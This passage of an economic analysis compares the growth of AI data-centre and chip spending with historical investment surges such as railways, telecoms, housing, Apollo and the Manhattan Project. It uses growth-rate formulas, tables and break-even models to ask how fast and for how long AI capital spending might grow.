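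These averages are not growth rates, but one can be calculated from the capacity figures. CNA puts installed capacity at about 57 gigawatts, so adding 183 gigawatts over seven years would increase it about fourfold, or by 23% a year. That is close to Davidson's rate for computing worldwide, although growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing because newer chips do more with the same power. A buildout that is enormous by historical standards can therefore involve fairly moderate growth if the base is already large.

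Comparisons in dollars are even less informative. The Indian Express reports that the accounting firm PwC projects the world could spend over $30 trillion on data centres by 2050. PwC says this "dwarfs" the railroad and dotcom booms even after adjusting for inflation. Spread over 25 years, it is $1.2 trillion a year, or about 1% of current world output. Adjusting for inflation doesn't account for economic growth since the 1870s, so almost any large modern project looks bigger than the railroads.

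### Speed in percentage points

Torsten Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) compares how quickly spending rises as a share of GDP during the fastest part of three booms. Slok is chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

| Boom | Fastest stretch | Rise in share of GDP | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | 2025–27 | 1.4% to 3.1% | 0.85 |
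| Housing | 2002–05 | 5.1% to 6.6% | 0.5 |
| Telecoms | late 1990s | – | 0.15 |

This measures speed better than a long average does, but the AI figure runs to 2027 and so depends on forecasts. Slok published it in August 2026, when the latest complete year was 2025. From 2023 to 2025, his series rises from 0.6% to 1.4% of GDP, or 0.4 percentage points a year, which is slower than housing at its fastest. Spending since then supports his forecast, as the hyperscalers are on course to add about 1.1 points in 2026 alone.

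Slok also compares companies' worldwide AI spending with US GDP, whereas his housing figure covers only construction in the United States. Counting only 72% of the AI spending lowers its annual rise from 0.85 to 0.6 percentage points of GDP. AI spending would still rise faster than housing did, but by about a fifth instead of 70%. Some of the capex also goes to land, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and buying land adds nothing to GDP.

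The gap between AI and housing is much wider when measured by growth rate. Housing's share of GDP grew by 9% a year in its fastest stretch, while AI's share grows by 49% a year in Slok's figures. Housing started from a much larger base, so slow growth could still add half a percentage point of GDP a year. British railways in the 1840s, which Slok leaves out, added 2.1 points a year from a starting share between those of AI and telecoms.

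Slok warns that a boom growing by 0.85 points a year can unwind at a similar pace, and his housing figures suggest the fall could be faster. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008. That is more than one point a year, at least twice as fast as it had risen. British railway investment fell by about 1.6 points a year from 1847 to 1850, somewhat more slowly than it had risen.

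The asset manager Vanguard uses a similar measure. Its chart lines up five investment cycles by their first year and plots the change in each one's share of GDP. A companion chart, *Cumulative returns of the broad U.S. stock market*, dates the railroad cycle from the 1850s, oil and gas from the 1980s and telecoms from the 1990s. The values below are approximate readings.

| Cycle | Rise in share of GDP (points) | Years after the start |
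|---|---|---|
| AI so far | 1.1 | 3–4 |
| Oil and gas | over 1.2 | 3–4 |
| Railroads | 1.3 | 5 |
| Post-war car manufacturing | 1.3 | 5 |
| Telecoms | 1.2 | 5–6 |

Averaged from the start, AI's share rose by about 0.3 points a year, similar to oil and gas and only a little faster than railroads. Vanguard describes AI as generally rising more sharply than the earlier cycles, which fits its recent slope, since the share fell slightly at first and then had to make up the difference. In December 2025 Vanguard forecast a rise of about 1.0 point around the fourth year, but AI passed that level earlier.

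Slok and Vanguard give very different figures for the same telecoms boom. In Slok's data the share rises by 0.4 percentage points to a peak of 1.2%, while Vanguard shows a rise of about 1.2 points. Telecoms companies' own capital spending implies a rise of about 0.6 points. The definitions must differ, and Vanguard's probably includes equipment that other businesses bought. Because the estimates vary so much, a modest gap between AI and telecoms means very little.

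### Years to a tenth of world output

Davidson's model stops the growth of spending on computing when it reaches 10% of world output. The time needed to get there depends on the growth rate:

years = ln(target share / current share) / (spending growth − GDP growth)

All the growth rates in the formula are instantaneous. Suppose that AI spending is the $801 billion of hyperscaler capex forecast for 2026, and that world output is $120 trillion and grows at 5% a year in money terms. The current share is then 0.67%, and spending has to rise 15-fold relative to the economy. At Davidson's 22%, this takes

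ln(10 / 0.67) / (0.22 − 0.05) = 2.7 / 0.17 = 16 years

The next table repeats the calculation with other rates. The last column shows how long growth at each rate actually lasted.

| Growth rate from | Instantaneous growth | Years to 10% of world output | Year reached | Length of the original surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telecoms, 1995–2000 | 19% | 19 | 2045 | 5 years |
| Davidson's estimate | 22% | 16 | 2042 | – |
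| NASA, 1961–66 | 42% | 7 | 2033 | 5 years |
| Hyperscalers, 2023–26 | 55% | 5 | 2031 | 3 years so far |

The telecoms and NASA growth rates give answers that differ by 14 years. At the telecoms rate, AI spending would have to keep growing for almost four times as long as telecoms spending did. Repeating the telecoms surge once, with five years of growth at 19%, would bring AI spending to only about 1.3% of world output. Even at NASA's rate, the rise would take two years longer than NASA's own. The growth rate of electric utilities from 1904 to 1924 would give about 47 years, and that of British railways in the 1840s would give four.

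Hyperscaler capex is an imperfect starting point because it includes ordinary cloud equipment and leaves out spending by many other buyers of computing. The error matters most at slow growth rates. If only half of the $801 billion counts, reaching the target takes five years longer at the telecoms rate but less than a year and a half longer at AI's recent rate. Davidson's 22% is also closer to a growth rate for the quantity of chips than for money spent. Subtracting his 3% for economic growth, instead of 5%, shortens the estimate from 16 years to 14.

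GDP growth could change too, particularly if AI succeeds. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's economists modelled growth of 5.4% in 2030 in a scenario where AI has a substantial effect, compared with 2% without AI. If world economic growth rose by the same amount, reaching the target at the telecoms rate would take 25 years instead of 19. At AI's recent rate, it would take about five months longer. But faster economic growth would probably also give companies a reason to spend more on AI.

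The largest uncertainty is how long AI spending will keep growing at its recent rate. Its average growth since 2020, excluding the 2026 forecast, is 29% as an instantaneous rate, which would give 11 years instead of five. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies 37%, which would give eight to nine years. A Wells Fargo analyst quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* says most investors expect AI capex to slow meaningfully in 2028.

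The consensus forecast in Slok's charts implies even slower growth. It puts hyperscaler capex at roughly 3% of American GDP, or less than 1% of world output, in each year from 2027 to 2029, so spending would grow only as fast as the American economy. If the world economy grew at the same rate, the formula's denominator would be zero and AI spending would never reach the target.

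## Which precedents fit AI

Average growth in past surges ranges from 11% a year for American utilities to several hundred per cent for the Manhattan Project, so a forecast of AI spending depends heavily on which surge AI resembles. The main candidates are private infrastructure booms, crash programmes, wartime munitions production and the chip industry's growth. They differ in ways that should affect how fast spending can grow and for how long.

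| | Infrastructure booms | Crash programmes | War production | Chip industry | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors, sometimes with state help | Government | Government | Chip makers, from sales | Large technology companies and their lenders |
| Must revenue follow? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Useful life of assets | Decades | Until the project ends | Until the war ends | Years | A few years for chips, longer for buildings |
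| Buyers | Many | One | One | Many, but a few dominate AI chips | A few |
| What is scarce | Money and, at first, engineers | Materials and skilled staff | Factories and workers | Factories and skilled staff | Power, memory and chips |
| Who is racing | Companies | States | States | Companies | Companies, perhaps states |

### Private infrastructure booms

Van Nieuwerburgh treats AI as an infrastructure boom because investors are building a large physical network for a general-purpose technology before they know how much demand there will be. Wachter and Wachter call the American railroads the closest historical analogue. They point out that the network kept growing long after its early crashes, from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and a peak of 254,000 in 1916. Companies abandoned about 63% of the peak mileage, but only decades later, after cars and motorways had taken their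 traffic.

Railroad mileage grew 7.5% a year from 1850 to 1890. Someone who expects AI to follow the railroads could therefore predict either a bust within a few years, based on railroad spending, or four decades of moderate growth, based on the size of the network.

The American railroad boom was also not purely private. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that the government financed the transcontinental lines from the start, as a wartime strategy to keep California in the Union, whereas rich companies are paying for most of the AI buildout. Brookings compares the government's land grants and long-term loans to railroads with the government guarantee that an OpenAI executive suggested to help finance AI infrastructure, a suggestion she soon softened. Ahamed writes in Fortune (2026) that after 1870, big European investors such as the Rothschilds also wanted a federal guarantee before they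 would underwrite American railroad bonds, but Congress would never have approved one. A guarantee for AI could make a surge last longer, because lenders protected from losses have less reason to stop lending when revenue disappoints.

Five companies decide most of the spending on AI infrastructure, whereas electrification had to wait for thousands of factory owners to rebuild their plants. This concentration helps spending grow quickly, but could also make it fall quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many large data centres have a single tenant, and that hyperscalers might respond to weak demand by moving work from leased buildings to their own.

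Competition between these companies pushes spending up further. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes some cloud companies' capex as defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose customers and partnerships with model developers. Wachter and Wachter cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who showed that companies racing for a prize only one can win will together invest more than is best for them as a group. Spending can therefore grow faster than total expected revenue would justify, at least until some companies give up.

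Wang and Chen call the analogy with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous", because AI has a different supply chain, a different way of making money and different ties to existing institutions. They still draw lessons from railways, which show that infrastructure can benefit society even when investors overpay, and from electricity, which shows that productivity gains may not come until firms reorganise. These lessons are reasonable, but they would hold equally well if railway spending had grown half as fast, so they give a modeller no particular reason to apply the railways' growth rate to AI.

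### How long the assets last

The most important physical difference between AI and earlier infrastructure is that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, compared with decades for railway track, power stations and fibre. Wachter and Wachter assume four years. About a third of the cost of an AI campus goes on buildings and power equipment, which should last longer than the chips.

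Shorter lives mean that revenue has to arrive sooner. Wang and Chen's simplified test is that AI investment pays if

annual revenue ≥ capex / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × money invested

Suppose a company spends $100 billion and its investors require a 10% return. Excluding running costs, it needs $12.5 billion of revenue a year if the assets last forty years, $35 billion if they last four and $60 billion if they last two. A railway company could survive a few disappointing years because its track would still have most of its useful life left, whereas an AI company that waits three years for customers may have to replace its chips.

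The short life of AI equipment also limits how far spending can fall, as long as customers still want the capacity. Keeping a $1 trillion stock of equipment at the same value takes $250 billion a year if it lasts four years, but only $25 billion if it lasts forty. British railway investment could fall by more than three quarters after 1847 while the network kept growing. If AI investment fell that far, computing capacity would probably start shrinking within a few years, unless better chips made up the difference.

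Kshirsagar's main concern is what a bust would leave behind. Other companies could buy a bankrupt railway or fibre network cheaply and use it for decades, but he thinks a data centre full of two-year-old chips would be worth comparatively little. That loss of value would be bad for society, though it might bring a second surge in spending sooner. Telecoms companies had so much unused fibre after 2000 that they had little reason to lay more, whereas surplus chips should become obsolete within a few years.

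### Whether suppliers can capture more of the value

Kshirsagar also argues that AI suppliers may keep more of the value they create than earlier infrastructure companies did. He identifies three limits on railways, utilities and telecoms companies:

1. They charged for use, such as freight by weight and distance or electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and regulators eventually limited many of their prices.
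2. They knew little about which customers were using the service most profitably.
3. They faced large barriers to entering their customers' businesses. Running a railway, for example, takes different skills and equipment from running a farm.

In his view, none of these limits applies fully to AI. No regulator caps the price of using a model. Hyperscalers can see from usage patterns which applications are succeeding, and they already sell office software that competes with their customers' products. The model also does much of the reasoning that customers' own code used to do. If suppliers can turn these advantages into revenue, they may earn enough to cover their capex, which would remove the usual cause of a bust.

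How much this matters depends on the share of AI's value that suppliers can keep. Van Nieuwerburgh's projected buildout needs about $3.7 trillion of revenue in 2032. If AI were worth a hypothetical $10 trillion a year to its users, suppliers would need to collect about 37% of that value. If they collected only 10%, they would take in $1 trillion, and the buildout would fail financially even though users had benefited greatly.

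The first of Kshirsagar's three points is the weakest. AI companies mostly charge every customer the same rate for the amount of text a model processes, much as electric utilities charge by the kilowatt-hour. Regulation also can't explain why the first American railroad boom was unprofitable. The crash came in 1873, fourteen years before the Interstate Commerce Act, and Kshirsagar says regulators took almost two more decades to enforce the act's limits effectively. The railroads were short of revenue because they had built competing lines and lines with too little traffic. Competition could also leave AI suppliers short of revenue, particularly if developers keep releasing capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kshirsagar considers open models the main way AI's benefits could spread more widely.

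His account of the industry's structure is also out of date. He describes Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive infrastructure provider, but Wachter and Wachter base part of their forecast of Amazon's capex on OpenAI's commitment to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips. A model developer that can choose between hyperscalers can bargain harder over prices.

Even if suppliers gain more pricing power, they won't necessarily invest faster. Wachter and Wachter note that companies trying to protect a monopoly would invest less for a given rise in productivity. Value capture is therefore a better reason to expect a long surge than a fast one.

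### Crash programmes and war production

The first argument for using wartime precedents is the size of AI spending. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) totals announced projects, including the $500 billion Stargate programme of OpenAI and its partners, at high hundreds of billions of dollars over five years. It describes this as more than the Manhattan Project or Apollo cost, adjusted for inflation, and close to the cost of a major mid-twentieth-century rearmament.

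The comparison with rearmament is misleading because the economy has grown so much. Commitments of $900 billion over five years come to $180 billion a year, or about 0.6% of American GDP, while the Second World War took 37.8% of GDP in 1944. Announced commitments also differ from money spent, as British railway shareholders' pledges in 1845 showed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that comparisons based on incompatible measures can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is, and the rearmament comparison seems to be an example.

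A better argument for using the wartime precedents is that AI could become a matter of national survival. If governments believed a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage, they might stop caring about revenue, give AI priority over other users of power and chips, and accept huge cost overruns. AI spending would then share the features of the wartime cases that seem to have mattered most for speed.

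*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* points out that grid capacity and engineers committed to data centres are unavailable for housing, manufacturing and electric transport. Until governments use wartime priority powers to direct such resources to AI companies, the companies have to outbid other users, so part of any rapid increase in their spending is likely to go on higher prices. The wartime precedents therefore belong in a separate scenario in which the state takes over, with its own probability.

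### Apollo or the Manhattan Project

In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the Apollo programme would be a better model, for reasons mostly unrelated to how fast the money could be spent.

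They think public distrust of a secret military programme would slow the adoption of AI. Such a programme could also start an arms race that the United States might lose, because AI needs a lot of electricity and China is good at building infrastructure. Above all, they expect AGI to be useful in many fields, so the country that applies it most widely will gain more than the country that invents it first. They propose a programme that would fund education, civilian applications, neglected lines of research, safety, data and energy, alongside diplomacy towards China.

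The real Apollo programme was much narrower than Chessen and Martell's version. It had one goal that everyone could check, while theirs has no obvious finishing point. In that respect their version looks more like American energy research after 1973, so a government that adopted it might spend more slowly than NASA did in the early 1960s.

Apollo is still a better guide to growth than the Manhattan Project, because a government AI project, like Apollo, would probably start from a substantial base, expand through contractors and need public approval for its budget. A government could keep the project's purpose secret, but it would have trouble hiding several gigawatts of data centres from electricity suppliers. The Manhattan Project could be the closer match if war broke out and legislators stopped questioning the project.

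### The chip industry's own growth

The chip industry is the most direct precedent, since AI depends on its factories, equipment and trained staff. Using it avoids having to guess how railway labourers compare with chip engineers. Its weakness, which Davidson's anchors share, is that the industry has never had to expand regardless of cost.

Extrapolating Nvidia's recent sales could instead overstate growth in the industry's ability to produce chips, because AI chips can displace other products. Wang and Chen also warn that customers may order twice as much as they need during a shortage, which raises revenue temporarily, and that a few hyperscalers and model developers account for much of the demand.

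The semiconductor industry's history also shows that rapid technical progress doesn't always bring rapid growth in spending. On Davidson's figures, FLOP per dollar grew at an instantaneous rate of 23% a year from 2008 to 2018, while semiconductor revenue grew at about 6% a year from 2012 to 2020. Buyers got far more computing each year without spending much more. A forecast that AI spending will grow quickly because AI is improving quickly therefore needs a reason to expect buyers to respond differently this time. The usual reason given is that AI can replace labour, which gives it a much larger potential market than earlier uses of computers had.

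### Recognised technologies that grew slowly

The best-known investment surges are remembered for their size, so a fair base rate should also include cases where powerful people saw a technology's value but spending rose slowly or stopped. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of such cases, but there are several.

Civilian nuclear power stalled in the United States. Utilities ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, then cancelled a large share of them. Chessen and Martell blame a loss of public trust, caused by nuclear power's association with weapons and by fear of radiation, even though they count only 11 deaths from the American industry in 70 years. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand were also major causes. China, by contrast, plans to build 150 reactors between 2020 and 2035, according to Chessen and Martell. The same technology can therefore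 stall in one country while another tries to expand it quickly, so a growth rate measured in a single country may reflect its politics and costs as much as the technology's value.

Governments have funded fusion research since the 1950s because they recognised how valuable cheap fusion power would be. Yet even ITER, the largest international project, costs under $2 billion a year. Researchers still haven't shown that a fusion plant can produce electricity at a useful price, so investors have had little reason to build plants in large numbers. Fusion is a poor precedent for AI in general because AI companies already have paying customers. It is a closer precedent for a specific goal such as human-level AI, if researchers can't find a way to reach that goal by spending more.

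Rural electrification was slow for another reason. By the 1920s nobody doubted the value of electricity, but private companies didn't expect to earn enough from supplying farmers, so much of rural America went without it for decades while cities had it. New public institutions with cheap finance then electrified the countryside in roughly fifteen years, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Davidson's wake-up assumes that powerful actors will pay to expand a technology once they recognise its value, but in this case widespread rural investment came decades later.

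A few slow cases can greatly change the base rate. Across six surges for which we have an average growth rate (the two British railway booms, American utilities from 1904, the Manhattan Project, NASA and telecoms), the median is 53% a year. Adding nuclear power, fusion and rural electrification, at an assumed 5% each, lowers the median to 21%. This is close to Davidson's rate, but a fourth slow case would lower the median to 16%, so the result depends too much on how many slow cases we remember to include.

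AI spending has grown about fivefold since 2022, so cases that never took off are less relevant than cases that took off and then stalled, such as nuclear power. But if wake-up in Davidson's sense has yet to happen, the cases that never took off matter too, because spending may not speed up again when it does.

### A different precedent for each quantity

A modeller can use different classes for different parts of AI spending. Davidson uses different evidence for computing and research, and Wang and Chen argue that investors should assess chips, cloud services, data centres and AI models separately because their economics differ.

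| Quantity | Most useful precedents | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output | Chip industry, war production | Chip factories are harder to build than munitions plants |
| Data centres and power | Electric utilities, railways | A few large buyers can order faster |
| Research staff | NASA's contractors, Cold War research | The chip industry already employs far more people |
| Largest training run | Manhattan Project's priority over scarce materials | A developer can raise its share of existing chips only so far |

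This approach prevents some mistakes, such as using NASA's hiring rate to predict how fast companies can build chip factories. It also shows that history is weakest as a guide to the largest training run, which has no equivalent in any of the infrastructure booms because a railway company couldn't gather most of the country's track in one place for three months.

A modeller who chooses a separate precedent for each quantity risks picking a fast one every time and ending up with a combination that has never occurred. The growth rates are also linked. A race between states would speed up growth in chips, research and training runs together, and a financial crash would slow all three. Suppose a forecast adds three growth rates, each of which could be wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about 17 points (10 × √3), but if they all go the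 same way, it is 30. Separate precedents give more realistic central estimates, but the modeller still needs scenarios in which everything speeds up or slows down at once.

### What current investment implies

Wachter and Wachter avoid choosing a precedent. They ask how much more productive AI must have become for companies' current investment plans to break even, and arrive at a factor of about 2.7. The calculation has four steps:

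1. In 2022 the five largest spenders invested $155 billion. If that just replaced equipment losing 25% of its value each year, they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of it.
2. In the model, the best amount of equipment to own is proportional to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of m, the companies want m times as much.
3. From 2024 to 2027, they replace old equipment once at the original level, expand to the new level, and then replace equipment at that level for three years. This costs 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m).
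4. Actual and projected capex for those years is $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal gives m = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69.

The result measures what managers appear to believe, and Wachter and Wachter accept that the managers could be wrong. The investment could be a bubble, or each company could be counting on customers that only one of them will win. To test the second possibility, they repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the sole survivor. The implied factor then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a winner-take-all race alone doesn't eliminate the jump. They also note that companies might invest too little, for example because managers are cautious, in which case the true jump would be larger.

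The factor of 2.7 also depends heavily on the 2027 figure of $1,090 billion, which Wachter and Wachter estimated themselves because no company had issued formal guidance. Applying their method only to 2024–26 gives a factor of about 2.0. The assumed life of the equipment matters too. With a two-year life, the middle of Kshirsagar's range, the original calculation gives 3.4.

The most interesting result for forecasting growth is that investment later falls, even if every manager was right about AI, because companies that have as much equipment as they want only need to replace it. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another productivity jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The table shows where annual investment settles in each case and the implied growth from 2027 to 2031.

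| Further jumps | Probability | Annual investment ($ billion) | Annual growth from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 441 | −20% |
| One | 50% | 1,186 | 2% |
| Two | 25% | 3,192 | 31% |

The probability-weighted average of the three levels is about $1,500 billion, which implies growth of only 8% a year. These figures leave out delays in building, which would keep investment high for longer after a jump. The 50% is also an assumption, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. Still, unlike comparisons of growth rates, the model shows that fast growth in investment may be a one-off adjustment to better technology, and that further improvements are needed to sustain it.

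The method can't supply a post-wake-up growth rate by itself, because it takes investment through 2027 as given and works backwards from it. It also has trouble explaining why AI investment has accelerated. Wachter and Wachter note that standard models of gradual adjustment predict the opposite, with investment growth slowing after a single jump. Either managers have kept revising their expectations upwards, or chip and power shortages stopped them from spending more at first. Rising expectations could continue to push up investment, whereas the boost from delayed spending would end once the backlog cleared.

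### A technology that helps to build itself

None of these methods allows for the possibility that AI will speed up the building of more AI. Whether this has a precedent depends on how strong the feedback must be to count as one.

Many technologies have helped to build themselves, at least weakly. Railways carried rails and iron to places where companies were building more railways. General Electric was using electric motors to make electrical machinery by 1895. If the motors raised its output by 20–30%, as contemporary reports claimed for other factories, and the gain came over ten years, they added 2–3 percentage points to annual growth. Computing is the closest case, because engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades. Yet on Davidson's figures, growth in FLOP per dollar slowed from 61% a year in 1970–2008 to 23% in 2008–18. Although the tools improved enormously,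 they did not keep up with the growing difficulty of further progress. On this view, past growth rates already include the effects of technologies that help to build themselves, so AI needs no special adjustment.

The other answer is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, might replace the people doing the work rather than only help them. In Davidson's model, software progress can accelerate once AI does all the software research, if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the research done so far, and each doubling brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, Davidson's central estimate. The same chips can then run about 2,400 researchers, so the next doubling of research takes only about ten months, even though it requires twice as much work. If each doubling brought only 0.8 doublings of efficiency, the next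 doubling of research would take almost fourteen months and progress would slow. Railways and power stations could not increase their own workforces in this way, so on this view history has no real precedent.

The second answer seems right about software, but it has less effect on forecasts of spending. Better software increases effective compute without new chips, and companies might respond by buying fewer chips or, if AI becomes more profitable, many more. For physical expansion, the feedback matters only if AI shortens the time needed to build factories and power supplies. If the number of chip factories doubles in the time it takes to build one, cutting that time from three years to one would raise growth from 23% to 69% a year, continuously compounded. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but permits, construction and equipment deliveries would still take time.
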